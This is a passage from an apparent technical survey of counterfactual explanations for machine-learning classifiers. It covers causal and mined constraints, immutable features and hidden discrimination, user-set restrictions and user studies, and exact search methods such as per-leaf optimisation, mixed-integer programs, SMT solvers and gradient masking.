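Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, build causal predictions into the distance. For a feature v with known causes, they replace the distance from the source value by

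distance from x_v to f(the values in x of the causes of v)

where f is the causal model's prediction. In the example, a debt of 20 after the degree would add nothing to the cost. A debt that stayed at 12 would lie 8 away from the prediction and would add 8/5 = 1.6. The search thus has a reason to include the side effect instead of ignoring it. Few people know the full causal model for a set of features, so the method also accepts a partial one, and it measures all the remaining features from their source values as usual.

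Data alone cannot supply these predictions. As Mahajan and colleagues point out, many people of the applicant's age may already have a Master's degree, so a counterfactual that adds the degree and leaves age unchanged looks normal. But the applicant cannot earn the degree without growing older.

The same limitation applies to rules that a program extracts from data. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) use rules that forbid combinations absent from a dataset, such as a Manhattan apartment with more than four bedrooms. Some of their rules compare the proposed record with existing ones. In their example, a home with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type must not have a smaller floor area. The data include a two-bedroom, two-bathroom condo of 1,400 square feet, so the rule excludes a one-bedroom, one-bathroom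 condo of 1,750 square feet.

Mined rules restrict what a record can look like, but they don't check whether a person could reach it from their current record. The sample rule for Adult, that nobody under 17 holds a doctorate, would let a 40-year-old gain one with no change in age. It also excludes nothing new in that dataset, where the youngest person is 17. One-way rules and links to age are therefore still needed alongside mined rules.

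### What these rules cost

In an early experiment from 2020, Karimi and colleagues searched for the nearest counterfactuals of 500 people from the Adult data whom a random forest had classified unfavourably. They used three distances: ℓ0 counts the changed features, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and ℓ∞ takes only the largest change. They then searched again, with age held fixed, for everyone whose counterfactual had changed age. They also applied the one-way rule to those whose counterfactual had lowered age.

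| Distance | People whose age changed | Added distance with age frozen | People whose age fell | Added distance if age may not fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | 13.2% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| ℓ1 | 20.4% | 100.3% | 7.4% | 61.3% |
| ℓ∞ | 84.4% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 13.9% |

The added distances are averages over the affected people only. The rules add no distance for everyone else, so across all 500 people, freezing age adds about 20% under ℓ1 and 28% under ℓ∞, while the one-way rule adds slightly less than 5% under either. The one-way rule adds less because roughly 60% to 70% of the age changes were increases, which it allows no matter how many years the person would have to wait.

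Under ℓ0 distance, the counterfactuals for 66 people changed their age. Of these people, 19 could instead change only their capital gains and 8 could change only their occupation, with no increase in distance.

Karimi and colleagues took the added distance as a sign that the forest's predictions depend strongly on age. The ℓ1 figures support this, but the 84.4% under ℓ∞ is harder to interpret. Because ℓ∞ measures only the largest change, the other features can change by smaller amounts without increasing the distance. A counterfactual may therefore include an unnecessary change of age.

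More recently, Sabu and colleagues compared four methods under the same fixed, one-way and causal rules. Only 43.1% of DiCE's proposals satisfied the fixed and one-way rules on Adult, and only 0.4% did on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. A mixed-integer method always satisfied them and still found a usable counterfactual for 97.0% of people on Adult and 99.1% on German Credit. The researchers' own method found one for every person. A usable counterfactual therefore existed for everyone under these rules, so DiCE's failures came from its search.

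Penalties that discourage violations are less dependable than hard rules. For example, Markou and colleagues generated counterfactuals for the Adult dataset that satisfied the constraint "age may not fall" in only 74.91% of cases.

Asael and colleagues found that between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals on four datasets broke linked rules extracted from the data. Repairing them increased the distance by less than 10% on most datasets and reduced the diversity of the proposals by about 3%. The increase in distance is probably understated, because DiCE also aims for variety and does not guarantee the nearest counterfactual, so the distance before repair was already too long. Asael and colleagues also proved that finding the nearest record that obeys a set of linked rules is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

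### When a constraint hides discrimination

A fixed feature never appears in an explanation, even if the decision depended on it. Suppose a bank's decision tree approved applicants of one race at a salary of $30,000 and everyone else only at $45,000. With race fixed, a rejected applicant earning $30,000 would learn that $15,000 more would have secured the loan, but not that applicants of the favored race were approved at their current salary.

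Barocas and colleagues raise this objection to counterfactual explanations in general, because such explanations favour features that are easy to change. They fear that an applicant may believe the outcome was within their control when it depended largely on race. They contrast this with US credit law, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four, and forbids them to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender's notice of these reasons may therefore need to include a feature that nobody can change. But the notices can be vague, since a lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too long or too short.

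The usual response is to run an unconstrained search for auditing and a constrained one for advice. In the loan example, the unconstrained search shows that the tree favours younger applicants, and the constrained search recommends a salary rise, which the applicant could achieve.

This reply is correct but incomplete, as the nearest unconstrained counterfactual is a poor way to detect discrimination. Giving age a heavier weight would make even the unconstrained search recommend the salary rise. The tree would still favour the young just as much, but the answer would not show it.

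A better test reverses the constraints by varying only the protected feature and fixing all the others. With the salary held at 30 and the debt at 12, the tree approves every age up to 36 and rejects every age above it, regardless of the weights.

This test fails if the model is not given the protected feature but uses proxies for it, as a postcode may be for race. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that neutralises such proxies and measures how each decision changes. The audit requires only the ability to query the scoring system, not a causal model or a measure of similarity between candidates, but it can only find the influence of proxies that the auditor has thought to neutralise.

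It is also unclear what it would mean to change somebody's race and nothing else about them. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) propose keeping characteristics such as race fixed and varying the initial conditions instead. They ask what would explain a different outcome for a person as they actually are. This makes fixing race part of the fairness analysis rather than an obstacle to it.

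An audit may also lead the bank to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes generating counterfactuals during training and penalising those that look unrealistic, except where the unrealistic value belongs to an immutable feature. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards realistic changes in the features that people can alter. This should make the model less sensitive to immutable features, so advice that leaves them fixed should require smaller changes.

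No form of audit helps a rejected applicant much if only the bank sees the result. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know that age or race played a part, even though no advice could suggest changing either. The bank can give both the reasons for its decision and suggestions for what to change, as long as it labels which is which.

### Who decides what can change

In most systems, the lender or its software supplier draws up the list of fixed and one-way features. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives the decision maker a new kind of power. A bank could declare a feature immutable because applicants cannot change it or because the bank would rather not discuss it. When several explanations are possible, the bank can choose the one that serves its interests. For example, it could tell an applicant how to qualify for a profitable high-interest loan but not for a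 cheaper one.

Even a well-meaning bank does not know which changes an applicant can make. Changing jobs may be easy for one applicant but impossible for another who is ill or caring for a relative. To find out, the bank would have to collect details about health, family and plans that it has no other reason to hold. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to give them advice that respects their choices. They compare this with hiring a lawyer, to whom clients also give private information and some control. Unlike a lawyer, however, a lender usually has no duty to act in the person's interest.

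It is therefore reasonable for the bank to list only changes that are impossible for everybody, and to publish the list so that applicants and regulators can dispute its entries. Difficult changes can stay available unless the applicant rules them out.

The bank should also tell applicants which features the advice assumes will stay the same. Someone told only that she needs a higher income may take a better-paid job, unaware that the model also counts her years with her present employer and that the search held this number constant.

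## Adding restrictions chosen by the user

Rules that apply to everybody leave open many changes that a particular applicant cannot or will not make. The applicant can exclude or discourage these in several ways:

| Restriction | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze a feature | x = s | no change of marital status |
| Cap a change | s − k ≤ x ≤ s + k | a salary within $5,000 of the present one |
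| Set a range | a ≤ x ≤ b | a loan of $12,000 to $15,000 |
| List acceptable categories | x is on the list | renting or a mortgage, nothing else |
| Limit the number of changes | at most p features differ from s | no more than two changes |
| Rate the difficulty | multiply the feature's cost by w | repaying debt is hard |

In the loan example, with lower ages already ruled out, a salary cap of 35 leaves debt repayment as the only option, at a cost of 2.0. If the applicant also refuses to bring the debt below 7, no option is left. The two limits still allow $5,000 more salary and $5,000 less debt, at a combined cost of 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, the same as the full salary rise in leaf B. But these two partial changes, even together, don't change the tree's decision.

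*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool in which users rate how hard each feature is to change. Each rating multiplies the cost of changing that feature: 0.1 for "very easy", 0.5 for "easy", 1 for "neutral", 2 for "hard" and 10 for "very hard". If the loan applicant rates a salary rise "hard", leaf B costs 3.0 and the search chooses debt repayment. If the applicant rates both changes "very hard", the costs are 15 and 20, and the search chooses the salary rise again, because only the ratio between the multipliers matters. Since none of these ratings rules out a change, the tool has a sixth, "impossible", which removes the feature from the search.

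### What current software accepts

DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* demonstrates two options. `features_to_vary` lists the features that may change and freezes the rest, while `permitted_range` sets the lowest and highest value of a numerical feature. For the loan applicant with both limits, the arguments would be:

`features_to_vary=['salary', 'debt'], permitted_range={'salary': [30, 35], 'debt': [7, 12]}`

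The demonstration uses a 27-year-old blue-collar worker from the Adult data, whom a random forest predicts to earn less than $50,000 a year. With no restrictions, one proposal was for the worker to be 85 years old with an associate degree. When only work class, education, occupation and hours could change, a request for four counterfactuals produced two, both with a white-collar job and more than 70 hours of work a week. A separate run kept hours between 40 and 60 and age between 22 and 50 but let every other feature change. One of its four proposals included getting married, and another was not a counterfactual because it left the predicted income class unchanged.

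The general rules are still needed when a user sets a personal range, because the range from 22 to 50 alone would let the 27-year-old become five years younger. A range can also exclude the present value, in which case the counterfactual has to change that value. With an age range of 30 to 50, the same worker has to be at least three years older, and a search among existing records with this range found no counterfactual.

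Requiring a feature to take a particular value can be useful when the change is going to happen anyway. Wang and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant, Eve, who is about to move into a newly bought condo. She restricts home ownership to "mortgage" and rates the change "very easy", so the tool can include it in its plans.

MATLAB gained a comparable function in release R2026a. According to MathWorks' documentation page *counterfactuals*, `ModifiablePredictors` specifies which features may change and `MaxNumModifiablePredictors` limits how many of them change at once. The page lists no option for a range or a difficulty rating. A user with a salary cap therefore has to filter the proposals after the search, and may have to discard all ten that the function returns by default even though a suitable one exists.

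### Three rounds with one person

The Adult example from Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada shows how restrictions accumulate. The table gives the exact changes for their 25-year-old machine operator, with a dash where the value stayed the same:

| Feature | Source value | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Black | Asian or Pacific Islander | – | – |
| Native country | United States | Peru | – | – |
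| Capital loss | 0 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Education | 11th grade | – | vocational associate degree | – |
| Marital status | never married | – | married, spouse in the armed forces | – |
| Hours per week | 40 | – | 39 | – |
| Work class | private | – | – | federal government |
| Occupation | machine operator | – | – | armed forces |
| Capital gain | 0 | – | – | 1 |

Round 1 had no restrictions, round 2 froze what the man cannot change, and round 3 added the user's own refusals.

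The answers satisfy every restriction but are still odd. In round 2, the man gains a degree without getting older. In round 3, he has an 11th-grade education but joins the armed forces, which normally require a high-school diploma or equivalent.

Part of the oddity comes from how distance is measured. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada appear not to have rescaled this dataset's features, judging by the figures they report. If so, one dollar of capital loss counts as much as one hour of weekly work, and a change of category adds 2 to the squared distance, because one 0/1 column changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The squared distances for the three rounds are then 5, 5 and 14. The second round did not increase the squared distance, because another answer was just as close, but the third nearly tripled it.

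Users should not have to forbid odd proposals such as a three-dollar capital loss. Sensible weights and a rule that ties education to age would remove most of these proposals before anyone saw them. Users could then add restrictions only on matters that they alone can judge.

### How quickly the options run out

In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as people can act on fewer features. Their main dataset is semi-synthetic, with applicants generated by equations modelled on the German Credit data. No applicant can act on age, gender or education, which leaves income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The researchers then let each applicant act on only three, two or one of these four features, chosen at random.

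The restrictions apply to a person's actions, not to the values that result. In the equations, a higher income also raises savings, even for someone who cannot change their savings directly. Freezing the savings column would prevent this indirect increase too, so it is stricter than "I cannot act on my savings".

Budde and colleagues compared two solvers. The exact solver uses the true equations and tries 25 values for every available feature. The learned solver, iCARMA, is a pair of neural networks trained to output changes directly, and it is much faster. A counterfactual counts as plausible if it is at least as likely as the applicant's original record under the distribution of the data.

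| Features the person can act on | Exact solver: validity | Learned solver: validity | Learned solver: plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.886 |
| 3 | 0.796 | 0.995 | 0.689 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.991 | 0.481 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.836 | 0.258 |

Validity is the share of applicants for whom the solver found a change that would win approval. The exact solver treats plausibility as a hard constraint, so all its answers are plausible, but it finds fewer of them when fewer features can change. The learned solver treats plausibility as a penalty and keeps finding answers, but when only one or two features can change, most of its answers are less likely than the applicant's original record.

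Most of the drop to 0.22 comes from combining personal restrictions with the plausibility rule. When Budde and colleagues removed that rule, the exact solver's validity rose to 0.876 with one available feature and 0.994 with two, although only a quarter of the answers were then plausible. Most applicants who could change only one feature could still get approval, but only with an unusual combination of values. The plausibility test is also strict. An applicant with a very common profile has to reach one that is at least as common, so the test may reject some realistic profiles.

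The average cost for the exact solver rose only from 0.057 to 0.077, but this average excludes people who received no answer. With one available feature, 78% of people received none.

Validity also depends on which features people can still act on. The exact solver's validity was 0.259 when the single available feature was more often income or loan amount, and 0.166 when it was more often savings or loan duration. In the equations, income influences savings and loan amount influences duration, so changing income or loan amount changes two features at once.

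On GiveMeSomeCredit, a dataset of real borrowers, only the learned solver could run, because nobody knows the true equations. When each person could act on only a random selection of the four available features, the solver's validity fell from 0.88 to 0.753 and its plausibility fell from 0.956 to 0.886.

Neither dataset included real user preferences, so Budde and colleagues drew them at random. Real restrictions are likely to cluster on certain features. In the user study of GAM Coach, 19 of the plans that people chose reflected a difficulty rating for the loan amount, and only one reflected a rating for the number of past-due payments. Budde and colleagues' results therefore show how fast the options can shrink, but can't be used to predict how many real applicants would have none.

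### Rankings instead of refusals

People can also rank the features from easiest to hardest without excluding any. A solver needs numbers, so Budde and colleagues convert each rank r into a weight. Their formula is equivalent to

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · ((r − 1)/(r_max − 1))^α

where r_max is the rank of the hardest feature and α sets how the weights are spaced. With four features and weights from 1 to 7, α = 1 gives 1, 3, 5 and 7, while α = 2 gives about 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7. A ranking contains no information about which spacing fits the person. With only two features, the weights are 1 and 7 whatever the value of α. If the loan applicant slightly prefers repaying debt to seeking a salary rise, the cost of the rise jumps from 1.5 to 10.5.

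Rankings left the exact solver's validity at 0.959, since they exclude nothing, but they made unwelcome advice less common. Without rankings, the solver's advice to 61.4% of applicants included changing the feature they had ranked hardest. The share fell to 44.3% with evenly spaced weights and to 38.7% with α above 1.

The learned solver's results changed far more. Evenly spaced weights cut its share of such advice from 85.2% to 2.9%, but also lowered plausibility from 0.886 to 0.532. When applicants scored each feature from 1 to 4 instead of ranking them, the share fell from 82.9% to 17.8%, and plausibility fell from 0.841 to 0.646.

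An applicant who ranks a feature last may mean that changing it would be unpleasant or that it would be impossible. In the second case, advice to change the feature is useless but still counts as a success in the validity figure, so a test based on rankings alone makes the system look better than it is. Budde and colleagues therefore want systems to have users state separately what they cannot change and what they would rather not change.

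### Gaps between social groups

If some groups can act on fewer or weaker features, advice that suits the average applicant will fail them more often. Budde and colleagues explored this in a simulation on the loan data. Each applicant could act on two features, which were more likely to be income and savings for those with a "privileged" profile, and loan amount and duration for those with a "non-privileged" profile.

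The researchers assigned race at random, so it was unrelated to the other features and the decision. They then gave the privileged profile to 90% of white applicants and 5% of non-white applicants. The resulting recommendations differed by race in both cost and plausibility. Auditors who assumed everyone could act on all four features would not have found these differences.

Before any personal limits applied, women received more demanding and less plausible recommendations than men. The difference grew even when the two profiles were assigned at random, and grew further when the top quarter of earners were given the privileged profile, because income and gender are related in this data. With profiles that depended on race, non-white women fared worst.

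The researchers built the unequal profiles into the simulation, so its results don't measure the size of such gaps among real borrowers. The results still give auditors a reason to collect data on what different groups can change before declaring a recourse system fair.

### Asking before the search or after it

Budde and colleagues favour asking users for their restrictions before the search. They worry that long exchanges afterwards would tire people and expose more of their private circumstances. Sorting a handful of features into "can change" and "cannot change" takes users little effort, and even the first proposal then fits their answers.

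People often do not know their restrictions until a proposal breaks one, so asking for them first is difficult. For example, few loan applicants would think to mention that they refuse to work 71 hours a week. *UGCE* (Fragkathoulas and Pitoura, 2025) starts from this observation and lets users add or change restrictions after each proposal.

Wang and colleagues studied such refinement with 50 crowdworkers in the United States and analysed responses from the 41 who answered at least half of a short quiz about the tool correctly. Each participant pretended to be a rejected loan applicant, using data from the lending site LendingClub. GAM Coach first showed five standard plans. Participants could then rate the difficulty of changes, set ranges, limit the number of changes and ask for five new plans, as often as they liked.

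Of the 41 participants, 33 chose plans that reflected their own settings and eight chose standard ones. Participants went through a median of three rounds and took 8 minutes and 38 seconds on average. The plans they chose changed about two features. Twelve participants lowered the maximum number of changes from the default of four; seven set it to one and five set it to two.

Preferences differed between people. The loan amount was "very easy" to change in six of the chosen plans and "impossible" in nine, so no default could have suited everyone. One participant rejected a plan because their income was fixed. Another was happy to use less of their available credit, which they thought was a good idea anyway.

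The figure of 33 out of 41 probably overstates the benefit of personal settings. The study had no control group, and a tutorial had just taught participants how to use the settings. Anyone who went through three rounds had also seen ten personalised plans and only five standard ones. Because the applicants were imaginary, a participant could promise to cut spending without having to do it.

*Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* made a more direct comparison and found a smaller effect. Before the search, 16 participants rated from 1 to 5 how hard each feature is to change. They then ranked ten counterfactuals for each of five people from the German Credit data, without knowing which ones used their ratings. All the counterfactuals respected general rules, such as not letting age fall. Ten of the 16 participants gave better average ranks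 to the counterfactuals that also used their ratings, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

General rules had a much clearer effect. In a companion study with the Adult data, all 18 participants preferred counterfactuals that followed such rules to those from plain DiCE. Personal restrictions may matter more than this contrast suggests. The second study was small, the two methods often returned identical counterfactuals, the scale had no option for "impossible", and the participants were judging changes to strangers' lives.

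People may find it easier to say which changes they refuse than to set priorities. Budde and colleagues cite a user study by Koh, Kim and Jo (2024), in which forbidding changes or setting ranges reduced frustration, while assigning priorities to features increased mental effort. They also cite Uth and colleagues (2025), who found that people were more satisfied when they could state preferences, but did not consistently react better when the advice followed those preferences. Satisfaction alone is so far weak evidence that a system has used people's restrictions well.

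These findings support first asking the person a short question about which changes are impossible, then offering several proposals that they can reject or adjust. Budde and colleagues suggest a similar combination, though none of these studies tested the combination against either method alone.

### Restrictions that arrive late

Each restriction the user adds after a search requires another search. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate counterfactuals and improves it by combining and mutating the best candidates. When the user adds a restriction, their method repairs only the candidates that violate it and continues the search from there instead of starting again.

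Repairing is faster than restarting but leaves more people without a counterfactual. On AdultCA, a newer collection of income records from 2023, repairing took 22 minutes for all 20,203 people and restarting took 58, but the share of people with a counterfactual fell from almost 100% to 57%. The share fell from 93% to 48% on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and from nearly 100% to 80% on Adult. It stayed above 92% on German Credit and HELOC.

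For a single applicant, the time saved by repair doesn't seem worth its lower success rate. Restarting took less than a fifth of a second per person on every dataset, which is too short to notice. It also found counterfactuals for most of the people for whom repair found none, so in those cases the search had failed, not the restrictions. If repair finds nothing, the system should restart before it tells the applicant that no answer exists.

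Fragkathoulas and Pitoura also applied one type of restriction at a time to the same feature. One-way limits had the lowest success rate on four of the five datasets, down to 16% on COMPAS. These rates are weak evidence of how restrictive each type is, because on COMPAS, freezing a feature gave a success rate of 34%, but a sequence of three different restrictions gave more than 93% in every order tested. The experiments had no human participants, so they also don't show which restrictions people add late.

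In the logs from GAM Coach, 32 participants tried out hypothetical values to see how the decision would change, although the task did not require it. They then set a preference for about half of the features they had explored this way, compared with 14% of the others. Exploring may have helped them discover what they cared about, or they may have explored the features they already cared about.

### Whether stated limits are true limits

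Among participants who rated a feature's difficulty, 28% immediately changed their rating, mostly to a more extreme one, such as from "hard" to "very hard". Among those who set a range, 88% immediately adjusted it. Wang and colleagues think people needed a few attempts to learn how the settings worked. Some of the range changes may just be small slider movements, but a first answer is not a reliable record of what someone can do.

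A restriction that is too strict causes different problems from one that is too loose. If the loan applicant says 35 but could earn 45, the search discards a usable plan. If no answer remains, the applicant at least has a reason to reconsider. If the applicant calls a salary rise "hard" when it is impossible, the search may return a plan that looks fine but cannot work, and the applicant may not find out until months later.

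Limits on individual features can also miss a restriction on combining changes. Somebody may be able to study for a better job or work extra shifts to repay a debt, but not both in the same year. Freezing either feature would rule out a change the person could make on its own. If only those two features can change, limiting the plan to one change is enough. With more features, the search needs a rule that forbids making both changes together.

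Budde and colleagues assume that people report their limits truthfully, because a false answer only gives them worse advice. This holds as long as the answers are used for nothing else. The researchers point out that people would have a reason to exaggerate their limits if a government offered help to those with no workable option. Applicants could also have a reason to hide their limits from a lender, since marking a higher income as "impossible" may make the lender doubt their ability to repay.

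GAM Coach avoids this second problem by running entirely in the applicant's web browser, so the preferences never have to reach the bank. However, the bank has to send its model to the browser, where a competitor or a fraudster could study it.

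## Enforcing the constraints during the search

The search has to find the nearest input that satisfies every constraint and receives the desired decision. Some methods guarantee both conditions, some guarantee only the constraints, and others just make violations less common. The choice of method depends on the model and on whether each constraint involves one feature or several.

### Decision trees, one leaf at a time

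A tree's decision changes in jumps, so a search has no slope to follow. But every input ends up in exactly one leaf, and each leaf has a fixed decision. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada therefore solve a separate problem inside each leaf of the target class and keep the answer with the lowest cost:

min over leaves i with label y of [ min over x in leaf i of E(x; s), subject to c(x) = 0 and d(x) ≥ 0 ]

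This gives the true minimum, because every valid counterfactual lies in one of those leaves. It works for any tree that sends each input down a single path, and it requires solving only one problem per target leaf. In a forest, however, the decision is constant only within each region where one leaf from every tree overlaps, and 100 trees with ten leaves each allow up to 10¹⁰⁰ such combinations, though most are empty.

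If every test, rule and cost term concerns a single feature, the problem inside a leaf splits into one small problem per feature. For each feature, the program collects all the limits: the leaf's own tests, the natural range, any one-way rule and any restriction from the user. The overlap of these intervals is [l, u], where either end may be infinite. The best value is then

x = median(s, l, u)

To prove this, let E(x) be the cost of moving the feature to x, and assume that E is convex, zero at s and never negative. If s lies in [l, u], the feature stays where it is at no cost. If s is below l, take any permitted value x. Since l lies between s and x, it equals (1 − t)s + tx for some t between 0 and 1, and convexity gives

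E(l) ≤ (1 − t)E(s) + tE(x) = tE(x) ≤ E(x)

No permitted value therefore costs less than l. The same argument with the directions reversed covers a source value above u.

The applicant has a debt of 12, and leaf C of the loan tree requires a debt of at most 2. Debt cannot be negative, and under a one-way rule it may not rise above 12. The values that meet all three constraints run from 0 to 2, so the closest allowed debt is median(12, 0, 2) = 2.

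The program must check that l ≤ u before it takes the median. In leaf A, the tree requires an age of at most 36, while the one-way rule requires at least 40, so no age satisfies both. But median(40, 40, 36) is 40, and the applicant's salary and debt already pass the leaf's tests. Without the check, the program would return the applicant's own rejected data as a counterfactual at a distance of zero.

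The formula puts any feature that has to change exactly on the edge of the leaf. In the trees of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, an input exactly on a threshold goes to the right, so the edge of a left-hand leaf belongs to its neighbour, which may have a different decision. Shrinking each leaf by a small margin solves this. They propose the same margin for a different purpose, to prevent a tiny change to a counterfactual from changing its decision.

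Sorting the leaf solutions by cost also gives the loan applicant a choice without extra computation. With the age rule in force, the options are a salary rise, with a cost of 1.5, and debt repayment, with a cost of 2.0.

The order of that list depends on how the cost combines changes. The best point within each leaf is the same whether the cost adds up the sizes of the changes, their squares or a mixture, but the choice between leaves can differ. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada are therefore wrong to state that the final answer is the same in all these cases. Suppose leaf B also required an age of at least 43. Its nearest point would then cost 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 with sizes, or 2.25 + 0.36 = 2.61 with squares. Leaf C costs 2.0 with sizes or 4.0 with squares, so switching from sizes to squares changes the choice from leaf C to leaf B.

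### Tests and rules that combine features

The search cannot treat the features separately if the tree is oblique or if a rule links features in any tree. As long as the tests and rules are linear, standard solvers can still find the exact minimum in each leaf. The problem is a linear program if the solver minimizes the sum of the sizes of the changes, and a quadratic program if it minimizes the sum of their squares.

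The size of a change is an absolute value, which is not linear, so the linear program needs an extra variable t for each change a. For the bank's linear rule, with the added condition that every $5,000 of extra salary takes a year, the program is:

minimise t(salary)/10 + t(debt)/5 + t(age)/5, subject to

- −t ≤ a ≤ t for each of the three features;
- (30 + a(salary)) − 3 · (12 + a(debt)) ≥ 40, the bank's rule;
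- 30 + a(salary) ≥ 0 and 12 + a(debt) ≥ 0, the natural limits;
- a(age) ≥ 0, the one-way rule;
- a(age) ≥ a(salary)/5, the linked rule.

Minimising the total reduces each t to the size of its change. Without the linked rule, the answer was to clear the debt and earn $10,000 more, with a total of 3.4. The rule adds two years for the raise, which increases the total to 3.8.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest starting each solver run from the source instance and removing redundant tests in advance. For example, a path that tests for a salary of at least 30 and later for at least 45 needs only the second test.

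Categories and IF–THEN rules need variables that can only be 0 or 1, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer program. Take the rule that a higher level of education requires at least four more years of age. Let r be a 0/1 variable and M the largest possible rise in education. Two linear conditions then express the rule:

a(education) ≤ M · r and a(age) ≥ 4r

If education rises, r must be 1 and age must rise by at least four years. If such a problem takes too long to solve, the solver can stop early and still return a permitted answer and a lower bound on the optimal objective value.

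In 2021, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada described their running time as a few milliseconds per person. Their results show this for small datasets without categorical features, but on the Adult data, which has 102 columns, an oblique tree took 570 to 810 milliseconds. Extra constraints added little time. With squared distance, the search took 710 milliseconds with no features constrained and 780 with 14% of them constrained. For trees with single-feature tests, the average time was at most 140 milliseconds on each of the six datasets. These timings are now mainly of historical interest.

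### Logic solvers

Karimi and colleagues take a more general approach called MACE (Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations). They translate the model, the distance and the constraints into a single logical formula. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

A decision tree gives one clause per leaf, for example "debt is at most 12, age is above 36, salary is at least 45, and the decision is to approve". Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. For each such unit, the formula states that either the input is at least zero and the output equals it, or the input is negative and the output is zero. Constraints can be added to the formula directly. A frozen age becomes "age = 40", an age that can only increase becomes "age ≥ 40", and an IF–THEN rule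 can be added unchanged.

An SMT solver does not minimise anything by itself, so MACE closes in on the smallest distance by repeated halving:

1. Set the lower bound to 0 and the upper bound to 1, the largest possible distance after scaling.
2. Add the condition that the distance is at most δ, the midpoint of the two bounds, and run the solver.
3. If the solver finds an input, store it and lower the upper bound to δ. If it proves that there is none, raise the lower bound to δ.
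4. Repeat until the bounds differ by no more than a chosen accuracy ε.

An accuracy of 0.001 takes ten runs of the solver, and 0.00001 takes 17. For the loan tree with the age rule, starting from costs between 0 and 4, the first four runs go as follows:

| Cost limit | Result | Minimum cost lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | input found | between 0 and 2 |
| 1 | proof that none exists | between 1 and 2 |
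| 1.5 | input found (salary of 45) | between 1 and 1.5 |
| 1.25 | proof that none exists | between 1.25 and 1.5 |

The lower bound proves that no permitted change within a distance of 1.25 would win approval. A heuristic search gives no such guarantee, so when it recommends a large change, it may have missed a smaller one. If the feasible set is empty, every run proves that no counterfactual exists within its distance limit, and the lower bound rises towards the maximum. A single run without a distance limit would establish this sooner.

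MACE's accuracy is set as an absolute distance, which matters when distances are small. They are small in credit-card data because bills and payments vary enormously, so an ordinary change divided by the range is a tiny number. On one such dataset, Karimi and colleagues compared MACE's answers for a decision tree with the nearest suitable record in the data, measuring distance by the total size of the changes. MACE's distance was on average 34% of the distance to that record at an accuracy of 0.001, and 4% at 0.00001. Many of the less accurate answers must therefore have been several times farther away than necessary.

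Additional clauses can also rule out answers the user has already seen. One example concerns a married man with a recent bill of $370 and a recent payment of $40, whom a model expects to default. With constraints on age, sex and marital status, MACE produced several alternatives, including these three:

| Latest bill | Latest payment | Education |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $368 | $1,448 | unchanged |
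| $0 | $1,241 | unchanged |
| $0 | $390 | graduate degree |

Each new answer had to differ from every earlier one in at least one feature. This rule prevents exact repeats but not near-repeats, since a difference of one dollar would satisfy it. Requiring a minimum distance between answers would be a stronger constraint.

The main drawback of MACE is its running time. The neural networks in the experiments had only two hidden layers of ten units, but 20 units with two alternatives each give about a million combinations. Karimi and colleagues report that these networks took up to three hours per person, but their detailed results include an average of 44,470 seconds, more than 12 hours, for the Adult data at the finest accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.001, decision trees took 4 to 18 seconds and random forests 9 to 69 seconds. These figures are a poor guide to how fast logic solvers are today,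 because they date from 2020, come from an off-the-shelf solver on one processor and leave out the constraints on what may change.

### Gradient search with masking and projection

If a model produces a score that changes smoothly with its inputs, a search can follow the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Masking and projection keep such a search within simple rules. Masking sets the gradient to zero for every frozen feature, so no step changes that feature. After every step, projection moves each feature that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. For a feature with range [L, U], this value is again a median, here of the new value, L and U.

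The bank's linear rule can illustrate this. In units of cost, its score rises fastest if the applicant earns $4,000 more for every $3,000 of debt repaid. Suppose each step makes exactly this change, and the applicant refuses to bring the debt below 6:

| Step | Salary | Debt before projection | Debt after projection | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 30 | – | 12 | −6 |
| 1 | 34 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
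| 2 | 38 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 42 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 7 | 58 | 3 | 6 | 40 |

From the third step on, projection undoes each change in debt, so only the increase in salary raises the score to the required 40. A search without projection would have stopped after four steps at a salary of 46 and no debt, and clipping the debt to 6 afterwards would have lowered the score to 28. If the applicant had frozen debt, masking would have allowed only salary to change, and it would have had to rise to 76.

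*ElliCE* uses both techniques. For one applicant in the German Credit data, an unrestricted search returned a counterfactual with a different age. With age frozen and a limit on the number of changes, the search returned one with a smaller, shorter loan.

Masking also helps keep the number of changes small. *ElliCE* first runs an unmasked search and ranks the features by the size of their gradients. It then unmasks them one at a time in that order, searching again after each one, until it finds a suitable counterfactual. Because it never masks a feature again, it may change more features than necessary.

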